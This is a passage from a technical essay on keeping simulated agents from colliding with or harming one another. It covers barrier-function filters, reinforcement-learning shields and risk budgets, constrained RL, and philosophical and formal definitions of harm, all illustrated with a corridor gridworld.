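When the requested velocities û1 and û2 break the condition, the filter searches for the closest permitted velocities, u1 and u2, by minimising |u1 − û1|² + |u2 − û2|² subject to the condition. Because the condition is linear in the velocities, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. With more agents, there is one condition for each pair, so ten agents require 45 conditions.

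Suppose that the agents are 1 m apart and each wants to approach at 0.5 m/s. Their combined speed of 1 m/s is 0.625 m/s too high, so the filter slows each of them to 0.1875 m/s. If A wants to advance at 0.5 m/s and B wants to wait, the filter slows A to 0.4375 m/s and makes B back away at 0.0625 m/s, because sharing the correction gives a smaller sum of squares than slowing A alone. A designer who thinks that B should be able to stand still has to put the whole correction on A.

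### Limited acceleration

Agents that can stop instantly always have a permitted choice, since standing still keeps h constant, but real robots and many simulated bodies need time to brake. If A and B can each brake at 2 m/s², their closing speed can fall by at most 4 m/s every second. With γ = 10, the filter allows them to approach at 3.75 m/s when they are 1 m apart. Stopping from that speed takes about 1.76 m, but they are only 0.5 m from the limit, so every choice they still have leads to a violation.

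*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) builds on earlier multi-robot work by taking braking into account. Its barrier function is the highest closing speed from which two robots could still brake in time, minus their actual closing speed. In the example, two robots 1 m apart can close at no more than 2 m/s.

With three or more robots this can still fail, because avoiding one neighbour may require moving towards another. Wang and colleagues give a stricter barrier function under which two robots can always brake to a standstill without getting too close. A robot brakes as hard as it can whenever its quadratic program has no solution. The supporting lemma assumes that both robots start braking at the same moment, and the proof doesn't cover a neighbour that keeps driving. In a simulation with two robots, the stricter rule altered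 their commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the basic version.

Wang and colleagues tested the basic filter on 20 simulated robots that started on a circle and all had to reach the opposite side. Without a filter, they would have met in the middle. They all arrived without a collision, both when one computer controlled the team and when each robot ran its own filter, though they took longer with individual filters. Individual filters scale much better. With 100 robots, the central computation took 238 milliseconds per update on a laptop, while a single robot's own took 8. But individual filters split each pair's condition into two shares, so they keep two robots apart only if both satisfy their shares, which a simulator can require of all its agents.

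Eight real wheeled robots also swapped places in a cramped workspace, and five drove in formation past fixed obstacles. These demonstrations were not repeated enough to estimate a failure rate. A year earlier, *The Robotarium* (2016) described a collection of small robots that outside researchers can control remotely. The operators apply a barrier filter to whatever commands users send, which is closer to what a world designer would do.

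### Continuous proofs and stepped programs

The proof that h stays non-negative assumes that the filter acts at every instant, but a program computes velocities once per step and holds them constant until the next step.

For agents that set their velocities directly, a short calculation closes this gap. After a step of length Δt at constant velocities, the new value of h is

h + (dh/dt)Δt + |u1 − u2|²Δt²

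The filter makes the first two terms sum to at least h(1 − γΔt), and the last term is never negative, so h stays non-negative throughout the step as long as γΔt is at most 1. At 60 steps per second, γ can be as high as 60. With γ = 100 and centres 0.6 m apart, the filter would allow a closing speed of 9.2 m/s, and one step later the centres would be 0.45 m apart, which breaks the rule.

This calculation relies on constant velocity during the step, so it doesn't cover bodies that accelerate. The pair approaching at 2 m/s from 1 m can just stop in time, but if the braking command takes effect one step late, at 60 steps per second, they end up about 0.03 m too close. The physics engine also adds errors. MuJoCo, for example, computes forces from continuous-time equations and then approximates the resulting motion over each step.

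The usual remedy is a safety margin. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) enlarges obstacles to allow for errors in the model and in the drone's estimate of its state. The paper tested a barrier filter on one simulated drone in 300 random MuJoCo environments, with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles each, and the drone never hit anything. That is a strong result for a program that runs in discrete time steps, but 300 trials without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1%.

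### Symmetric agents that stall

The drone sometimes failed to reach its goal, and every failure was a deadlock in which it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. Agents can also deadlock with each other, as they can on a grid. If A and B meet head-on and each is trying to get past, the smallest change to their velocities that keeps them apart slows them down without turning either to the side. They creep towards the minimum distance and stop making progress.

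Wang and colleagues break the symmetry with a traffic rule. When a robot has stopped even though its own controller is commanding it to move, the program nudges it to its left, or loosens the limit on its left and tightens the one on its right. All the robots involved then circle clockwise around each other. This doesn't help a robot that has no room to move, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that livelock might still occur.

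Deadlock remains an open problem in newer work. *Geometry-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance via Bernstein Polynomial Approximations* (2026) extends the method to robots that aren't round and notes that they may deadlock. In *FORMULA* (2026), four simulated robots with crossing paths can stall in front of an intersection until the system detects the stall and adjusts their targets. The paper describes its barrier functions, which are neural networks, as reducing collisions, a weaker claim than ruling them out.

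*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) presents a method meant to prevent both collisions and deadlock. It adds a term to the optimisation objective that encodes how each pair of robots should yield to each other. A minimum distance applies equally to both robots, so the designer has to decide which one goes first.

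## Filters that look ahead, compared with learned avoidance

On an ordinary grid, an agent can always avoid a collision by waiting. Suppose instead that the middle row of the corridor world is slippery, so waiting does not immediately stop a moving agent. B has run out of energy in column 6, and A approaches from the left. A can only ask to go east or to wait. Going east moves it one column and leaves it sliding. If it asks to wait while sliding, it slides one or two more columns, depending on the floor, and then stops. Suppose also that someone else wrote the simulator and that it permits collisions, so the designer can only put a filter in front of it.

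A filter that checks only one step ahead acts too late here. When A is in column 4 and tries to move east, the filter allows the move because column 5 is empty. A is then sliding in column 5, and both of its actions make it collide with B.

### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the problem as a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among their possible outcomes, and the agent wins if nothing ever breaks the rule. A standard procedure finds all the states from which the agent can be sure of winning:

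1. Begin with every state that does not itself break the rule.
2. Remove each state in which no action keeps all possible outcomes inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The shield then allows an action only if all of its possible outcomes are in the set that remains.

In the slippery row, A can stand in columns 1 to 5 or slide in columns 2 to 5, which makes nine states. The first round removes "sliding in column 5", because both actions end in a collision. "Sliding in column 4" stays in the set for that round because going east leads to "sliding in column 5", which had not yet been removed. In the second round, going east leads to a removed state and waiting could carry A two columns into B, so "sliding in column 4" is removed too. If A is sliding in column 3, it can wait and will stop in column 4 or 5. Both of those states are still in the set, so the third round removes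 nothing.

| A's state | Outcome of the procedure | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in column 1 or 2 | kept | east, wait |
| Standing in column 3, 4 or 5 | kept | wait |
| Sliding in column 2 | kept | east, wait |
| Sliding in column 3 | kept | wait |
| Sliding in column 4 | removed in round 2 | none |
| Sliding in column 5 | removed in round 1 | none |

The guarantee follows by induction, as it did for the simpler corridor. A starts in the set, every state in the set has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action leads out of the set. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did afterwards.

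This can still be very restrictive. Once A reaches column 3, it can never move further east, because a step into column 4 might end in a collision, even if the floor nearly always stops A in time.

Rules with deadlines or delays work in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so it can add 6 litres before the controller can close it. The computed shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

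Computing a shield takes little time in small worlds. It took 2 seconds for a nine-by-nine grid with walls and bombs, and 0.6 seconds for a larger grid with a moving opponent. The computation needs a model of what each action can lead to. This model can be much coarser than the world, but it must include every outcome that can happen. The designer of a simulated world can get these outcomes from the transition function, but someone building a shield for a real robot has to estimate them, such as how far the robot might slide.

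### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides shields into three types according to how they deal with forbidden actions:

- Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If A is sliding in column 3, "wait" is its only option.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely and swaps a forbidden choice for an allowed one, which the shield picks at random or takes from a fallback controller.
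- Projection swaps a forbidden choice for the closest allowed one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous choices such as speeds. The barrier filters described earlier work this way.

The paper compares all three on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. It combines them with five learning algorithms and repeats each training run with ten random seeds. Unshielded agents broke the safety limits during training, and some continued to do so after their performance levelled off. No shielded agent ever broke them. The proof predicts this, because the random disturbances in these tasks stayed within the bounds that the shield assumed. The benchmark therefore checks the software and compares performance, but it doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

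Replacement earned the highest rewards on average. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the program needed a fallback. Projection also tends to put the agent at the edge of what is allowed, which leaves fewer safe actions for the next step. Masking is easy when the agent has only a few separate actions. For continuous actions, the paper's own version works only if the allowed actions form a box centred in the full range, and its results on the drone were mixed.

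Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the shield intervened improved both replacement and projection. With the penalty, agents needed fewer interventions and received more reward than the average unshielded agent. Shields and learned avoidance can therefore work well together, because the shield provides the guarantee while the penalty trains the agent not to rely on it.

### Shields for several agents

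If B could move in the example above, the shield would have to consider every combination of the two agents' states and actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it does in the search through reachable states. Ignoring energy, an agent that can stand or slide in four directions has 105 states and five actions, so each additional agent multiplies the combinations by 525. Two agents have about 276,000 combinations, and five have about 4 × 10¹³.

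The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own shield, but the designer must then decide what each shield assumes about the other agents. If agent A's shield must allow for anything agent B might do, A may have no safe action, because B can move into A when A is cornered. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that designers often weaken the rule for this reason, so that a collision does not count against an agent that could not have prevented it. The weaker rule may be sensible for self-driving cars, but it does not guarantee that agents never collide.

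With a compositional shield, each agent can instead assume that the others obey their own shields. This restores the guarantee but wastes space. An agent that sets off needs up to three columns, one for the first step and two for the slide that follows when it asks to wait. With three empty columns between A and B, a joint shield can let either of them set off while the other waits. Separate shields have no information about the other agent's next move, so if they treat the agents equally, they have to reserve three columns for each, and neither agent could set off towards the other with only five empty columns between them. The designer can avoid this by giving A the whole gap, but then B always has to give way.

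Factored shielding divides the map into regions, each with its own shield. The same problem arises at the borders, where each shield has to leave room for agents that might enter from a neighboring region.

### Risk per step and risk over a whole run

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. In a world where every action carries some risk, they would block every action. A designer might therefore allow any action with at most a 1% chance of causing a violation at that step. But an agent that takes a 1% risk at every step has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of causing at least one violation in 100 steps.

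Many probabilistic shields give no guarantee about safety over a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common type that blocks any action that raises the risk too far above that of the safest option. This type gives no guarantee for the whole run because it judges each action separately.

They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a limit on the whole run and still allow every agent that respects the limit. In an example equivalent to theirs, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut that always ends in a violation, and the chance of a violation during the run may not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the shortcut in only one of the rooms is within the limit. But if the shield allows both shortcuts, an agent that takes whichever it finds will violate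 the rule every time. The shield therefore has to block one of the shortcuts, which obstructs an agent that would have taken only that one. It can't make an exception for that agent because it has information only about the room the agent entered, not about what the agent would have done in the other.

Philosophers have found a similar problem with moral prohibitions. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider the view that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever good it would do. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting him, the prohibition will also rule out many ordinary acts that carry a tiny risk of killing someone. So suppose the prohibition applies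 only when the chance of innocence is above 5%. If two such skiers are on different slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, the rule permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

In *Absolutist AI*, Mitchell Barrington (2023) defends training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they might produce. He argues that such constraints would guard against the worst results of giving a system the wrong goals, and would make the system easier to correct or shut down. Such a system would not maximise expected value, but he denies that this would make it irrational. In a world with chance outcomes, the designer still has to decide how much risk the constraint allows and over what period.

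### Shields with a risk budget

The most direct way to limit the risk of a whole run is to divide the limit among its steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses step limits that add up to no more than the limit for the run. A total limit of ε over T steps can be split into equal limits of ε/T, so a limit of 1% over 100 steps allows 0.01% per step. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following a cautious backup policy. If this risk is above the step's limit, the backup policy acts instead. Equal limits can be too strict, because the shield will block a single action with a risk of 0.5% even if the agent takes no other risks in the run.

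Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide how to divide its allowed risk among possible outcomes. The agent carries a risk budget from step to step, and with every action it assigns a new budget to each possible outcome. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. Suppose A has a budget of 1% and is considering a step with a 10% chance of ending in a slide. Even the most careful agent would collide in 5% of those slides, so A has to assign that outcome at least 5%, which uses up 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. That leaves up to 0.5% / 0.9, or about 0.56%, for the outcome in which A doesn't slide.

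This also deals with the two rooms. Before the coin toss, the agent can assign a risk budget of 100% to either room and 0% to the other, for an average of 50%, but it can't assign 100% to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their shield allows every safe policy. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because here the agent has to commit in advance to how it will divide the risk, including for rooms it may never enter.

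Heck and colleagues offer another solution that doesn't require this commitment. Their shield starts out restrictive and permits more actions in the situations it encounters, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The permissions it grants first affect which agents it obstructs. In their experiments, it was much less restrictive than other safe shields, but it may have to store many situations.

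All of these guarantees depend on the shield's information about the world. RECREG guarantees safety from the start of training only if it has the exact transition probabilities. It can also estimate them, or learn the risk of each action directly, but its guarantees then depend on how accurate those estimates are. The shield with a transferable budget uses sampled data to estimate a range for each probability, then calculates risk from the worst values in the range. Its guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges, so if there is a 95% chance that they contain the true probabilities, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk of a run is below the limit.

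Some recent shields drop the limit on total risk over a run to keep the computation manageable. The shield that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* checks whether the agent can keep the risk low over a fixed number of future steps, and ignores any risk the agent has already taken. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the risk of an action, estimated from data, is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious version of the shield blocks the action and an optimistic version allows it. The cautious version is safer, but it can prevent the agent from collecting data that would show the action is acceptable.

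The designer of a simulated world can usually look up the exact probabilities in the code. The main obstacle is then the number of states, as it is for shields with several agents.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

The usual way to produce learned avoidance is to give the agent a cost as well as a reward and train it to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

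Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. (Reward and cost can have different discount factors.)

Suppose each collision counts as 1 and γ is 1. A limit of d = 0.01 then allows one collision in every hundred runs, or a hundred collisions in one run out of ten thousand. At most 1% of runs can contain a collision, since each of those runs counts for at least 1. Discounting removes this bound. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for only 0.0066, so an agent that collides at step 500 of every run still meets the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem by giving violations the same weight whenever they happen.

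*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which the best agent takes a risky action half the time. Its average cost is 0.5, exactly the limit, but every run in which it takes the risky action exceeds the limit. A classical shield would block that action entirely and lose its reward. The paper's method adds a shield with a risk budget, but this shield also limits only the average cost, and how well it does so depends on how accurately the agent has learned to predict future costs.

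Published tests have often set generous limits. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that made this a standard objective to test. The limit in its experiments was an average cost of 25 per run of 1,000 steps, so an agent could do something unsafe in every run and still satisfy the constraint.

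A more recent comparison suggests that constrained training alone may prevent only a small share of violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cross a simulated town without entering a military zone or driving among pedestrians during school hours. The agents choose longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, rather than single steps. The method learns to estimate how likely each manoeuvre is to be safe throughout and makes the agent less likely to choose dangerous ones.

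On the larger of two maps, an agent using this method committed 87% fewer violations during training than an unconstrained agent that chose among the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than an agent trained with a cost limit, which implies that the cost limit alone prevented only about a quarter of the violations. The results are averages over ten training runs. The team was testing its own method, so the true advantage may be smaller.

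On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of the one it chose, as if the floor were slippery, so braking close to pedestrians may fail. Ascari and colleagues report far fewer violations with their method than with the others on this map too. Their method makes dangerous choices less likely but doesn't rule them out. Estimating the risks before training brought violations on the larger map close to zero, in a test that assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors.

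Alshiekh and colleagues found similar differences between shielded and unshielded agents. Their simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In one of their grid worlds, an unshielded agent given large penalties for unsafe actions ended training with a lower reward than a shielded one. They also considered punishing a shielded agent whenever it chooses a forbidden action. The agent can then learn to avoid such actions without ever taking one, but it isn't guaranteed to stop choosing them, so the shield must stay on after training.

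## What it means to harm an agent

A designer can list the states in which two agents share a cell, so a shield can keep the world out of those states. Harm usually depends on more than the current state. For example, if agent B's energy is 0, agent A may have starved it, or B may have wandered until its energy ran out.

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. Suppose A sits on the food while B waits in column 5 with 4 energy, ready to set off as soon as the food's cell is free. If A had left for good at the first step, B would have reached the food just in time. Instead, A stays and B runs out of energy, so A harms B on this account.

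### Preemption and failure to benefit

Suppose a third agent, C, stands beside the food and will permanently occupy its cell if A doesn't. B starves whatever A does, so on the comparative account A doesn't harm B. C doesn't harm B either, because it never gets to the food. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack seems harmful, but without it the cannonball would have killed him.

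The account also implies harm where most people see none. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Some omissions do seem harmful, though. Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who neglects to give a patient the standard treatment with a bystander who has no duty of care. The patient dies in both cases and would have had a better chance with treatment, so the comparison alone doesn't distinguish the doctor from the bystander.

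A's behaviour on the food cell is hard to classify for the same reason. A takes nothing from B, whose energy falls by one at every step because the designer programmed it that way. But A's body blocks the only cell that could save B.

Several philosophers have tried to repair the account. *Harming as making worse off* counts an event as harm only if it makes a person occupy their level of well-being, not if it merely allows them to. On this view Batman does not harm Robin, but A arguably does some making and some allowing. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces the problem to judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to the situation. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a version designed to handle preemption. Critics of several earlier repairs maintain that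 none of them solved the preemption problem.

### Rival accounts

Some rival definitions drop the comparison and define harm as causing a bad state. Richens and colleagues quote Elizabeth Harman's list of bad states, which includes pain, disease, disability and death. This gives the natural answer that Batman's heart attack harmed him, because it caused his death whatever the cannonball would have done. But people can be harmed without ending up badly off. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot. The thief surely harms the winner, although having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. Similarly, if the designer of the corridor world defined a bad state as energy below 3, A could drain B from 10 to 3 without harming it under this definition.

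Another option is to compare the victim's condition before and after the event. Batman was alive and then dead, so he suffered harm, while Robin has as many golf clubs as before. But if someone gives a recovering patient a poison that halves the speed of recovery, this test misses the harm, because the patient still gets better every day. In the corridor world, the more common mistake is to count harm where there is none, because B gets worse at every step away from the food, even when it is alone.

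Matthew Hanser's event-based account covers the poison case by counting both losing a good and being kept from gaining one as losses. Richens and colleagues object that the account doesn't connect losses to their causes, so it can't distinguish deaths caused by a doctor from deaths caused by the disease. A rule against agents harming each other has to connect losses to their causes.

### Bradley's proposal to abandon the concept

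Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that the concept is "a Frankensteinian jumble". He set out seven demands on a theory of harm, one of which is that it must give the right verdicts in clear cases. The comparative account, he argued, faces counterexamples that seem fatal, and no alternative has caught on. Harm should therefore "go the way of phlogiston", in a phrase that *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes, and moral theory should use better-behaved notions. (Phlogiston was a substance that chemists once believed burning things released.)

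One way to resist is to question the demands, as Rabenberg (2015) does in *Harm* by objecting to two of the seven. Another is to defend the comparative account, as *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* does against five objections, including preemption and failure to benefit. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* argues that the comparative account and its causal rival are probably both false, and offers a new analysis. Recent replies to Bradley include Folland (2025), *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*.

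A designer can follow Bradley's advice even while philosophers disagree about what harm is, by writing the rule in terms of something more clearly defined, such as loss of energy. However, the rule may then permit some harms and forbid some harmless acts.

### Harm as a formula

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. It compares the agent's action, a, with a default action, ā, which somebody has to choose. With a finite number of possible outcomes, the harm is

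h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here x is the situation, y is the outcome that occurred and U is the victim's utility, a measure of how well things go for them. The sum covers every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum sets the term to zero when the default would have been no better. A matching formula for benefit covers cases where the default would have been worse.

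Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Recovering untreated, resisting treatment 1 and being allergic to treatment 2 are independent of each other. Patients given treatment 1 die only if they resist it and would not have recovered untreated, which happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

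If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment, then the expected harm of treatment is the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated. The expected benefit is the share who live but would have died untreated.

| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

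Both treatments raise the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for each. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer either. If it subtracts a penalty of λ times the harm, with any positive λ, it prefers treatment 1, as Richens and colleagues say doctors do.

They also applied the formula to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

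### Agents that cannot reason counterfactually

Recovery rates can't show that treatment 2 is more harmful. Richens and colleagues prove a general result about agents that learn from such data. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary reward does. An action is "strictly harmful" if some other action would give the victim at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

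The theorem applies when the agent has at least two actions besides the default and the victim's utility depends enough on the outcome. Then, for any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent can maximise the objective perfectly and still choose strictly harmful actions. Retraining the agent in the changed world doesn't solve this.

For example, suppose a trainer penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, so the agent learns to choose treatment 1. If treatment 1 instead caused the fatal allergies and treatment 2 were merely ineffective in some patients, both recovery rates would still be 80%. A retrained agent would see the same data and choose treatment 1 again, even though it would now be the harmful one.

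The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but it does not show that such a change is likely. The designer of a simulated world also has an advantage over a doctor, because a program can compute what would have happened by saving the state of the world, substituting the default action and running the same events again with the same random numbers.

The designer still has to choose the default action for measuring harm, and waiting, the safe default for the co-location rule, doesn't work in the corridor world. If waiting is the default, the formula assigns no harm to A for staying on the food, because it compares A's behaviour with the same behaviour. Stepping off the food also fails as a default if the program replaces only one of A's actions at a time. In each comparison, A steps off and returns at the next step, before B can get there, so B still starves.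 Each of A's actions therefore has a harm of zero, although together they starve B. To register the harm, the program has to replace A's behaviour over the whole run, for example with a policy of taking turns.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The victim's actual utility is below d.
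- For some alternative action, the choice of the actual one caused this outcome in place of a better one.

Northcott had made a similar proposal in *Harm and Causation* (2015). It defines harm as being caused to be worse off and analyses causation as a contrast between alternatives. Beckers and colleagues add the default and a precise definition of cause from Halpern's earlier work. Under that definition, one may test whether an action caused an outcome by changing the action while holding other facts at their actual values.

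Holding some facts fixed deals with preemption. In the example with C, A takes the food, C doesn't, and B starves. If we change only A's action, C takes the food and B starves anyway. But if we change A's action and hold fixed that C doesn't take the food, B eats. A's action therefore caused B to starve, and if the default is that B gets to eat, A harmed B.

The default also separates harm from failure to benefit. Robin had no claim to new golf clubs, so the default is that he has none, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where tips are unusual, because the default differs even though the causal structure is the same.

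The choice of which alternatives to include in the model can matter just as much. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. Under the definition, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because the only alternative in the model was worse. Bob believes he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that alternative, the car strictly harmed him.

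### Where the definitions disagree

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm as the largest value, over all the alternatives, of

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u(o) is the victim's actual utility and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome that the action prevented. Applied to the medical example, with recovery as the default, this gives an expected harm of 0.20 for treatment 2, because it caused every death that followed it. For treatment 1 it gives 0.16, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those.

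Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that people normally call a failed treatment less effective than the alternative, and reserve "harmful" for treatments that do worse than no treatment.

They also describe cases in which the rival definition, from Beckers and colleagues, gives strange results. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. That result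 is doubtful, though it comes from the same step that gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently, by letting the user of the formula exclude certain causal paths, such as the effect of A's action on C. They admit that this choice depends on the question. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and thereby stops another thief from taking $2, seems to harm him, but someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture arguably doesn't. The two cases have the same causal model, so a program given only that model couldn't determine which calculation to use.

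An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* from 2026 connects this dispute to one in precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients whenever treatment is better on average. Mueller and Pearl appear to favour giving harm extra weight. By their measure, one treatment has a 40% chance of benefiting a patient and a 10% chance of harming them, so it is acceptable as long as a harm counts for less than four times as much as a benefit. Beckers and colleagues point out that this measure again uses the absence of treatment as the default.

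Both definitions require a causal model, a utility for the victim and a baseline. The designer of a simulated world already has the causal model in the transition function, but using it can be slow. A proof by Beckers and colleagues implies that applying their definition probably takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. They expect practical models to be small, but a run with ten agents and 100 steps has at least 1,000 action variables.

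The designer has to supply the utility and the baseline. Neither team gives a general method for choosing the baseline, and both regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage. That freedom is reasonable for analysing a court case, where people can argue about the right comparison afterwards, but a hard constraint needs a baseline fixed before the simulation starts.

### Losses of a simulated agent

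Neither formula restricts who can be a victim. Beckers and colleagues allow the utility to reflect someone else's view, such as a parent's view of whether a child needs ice cream. A designer can therefore choose any recorded quantity as B's utility.

The simplest option is to define harm as damage, which in the corridor world means lost energy. If the designer instead defines harm as a setback to B's goals, ordinary competition can count as harm, because when A and B both want the food cell, whichever gets there first harms the other. If harm means reducing the number of cells B can reach, A harms B by standing in the corridor, even if B has no reason to leave its room.

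Deletion is harder to assess because a deleted agent has no energy level, so the designer has to assign a utility to not existing. If that utility is 0, the same as for having no energy, deleting an agent that has already run out of energy does not lower its utility. If the designer assigns no value, the agent's utility before and after deletion can't be compared.

Pausing may cause no loss or a large one. If the program stops the whole world and later resumes from the same state, every later state is the same as it would have been without the pause, so comparing states cannot reveal a loss. If the program pauses only B, A may take the food in the meantime, and B may starve if its energy keeps falling.

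Copying B creates a second agent that competes for the food, which can leave the original worse off. It is less clear whether copying can harm the copy, because without copying it would have had no life to compare with this one. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An account that defines harm as being put in a bad state avoids the problem because it makes no comparison, but Gardner (2014) considers that account inadequate and argues that other definitions of harm might still solve the problem. If the program then deletes one of two identical copies, the loss depends on whether the designer assigns utility to each copy or to B as a whole.

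Changing an agent's memory can also change its goals. Suppose A edits B's memory so that B no longer wants food. B is worse off by its old goals but not by its new ones. A rule that judges harm by B's old goals protects B from this manipulation, but B's goals may also change through ordinary learning, so the rule would have to distinguish persuasion from tampering.

### Recorded loss and moral harm

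All of these losses are differences between recorded or computed values, and they may not be bad for anyone. Johansson and Ekendahl, quoted on the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* page, argue that an aborted fetus can't be harmed because it has no level of well-being. If B has none either, the same argument implies that B's energy can fall to 0 without harming it in the moral sense. A commenter on the page objects that this view of well-being is too narrow, citing a tradition in which a thing does well when it is as it ought to be. On that view, B might do badly without feeling anything, though it is unclear whether a designer's purpose for B settles how B ought to be.

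If some simulated agents have welfare, the recorded quantity may not track it. An agent could suffer while it still has 10 energy, or run out of energy without losing anything that matters to it. A rule that protects B's energy could then hold in every run and still allow moral harm. A designer would need evidence about the agents' welfare, as well as a proof about the program, to claim that simulated agents can't harm each other in the moral sense.

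## Turning harm into a rule the simulator can check

A transition function can apply a harm rule only if the rule refers to data that the program stores or can compute. The designer therefore has to replace "no agent may harm another" with a more exact rule, then check that its results are sensible. The following cases can test such a rule in the corridor world, with a few additions such as messages between agents and food that can run out.

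- Push: B waits in column 6. A, in column 5, shoves it one cell east into the right-hand room. B loses no energy.
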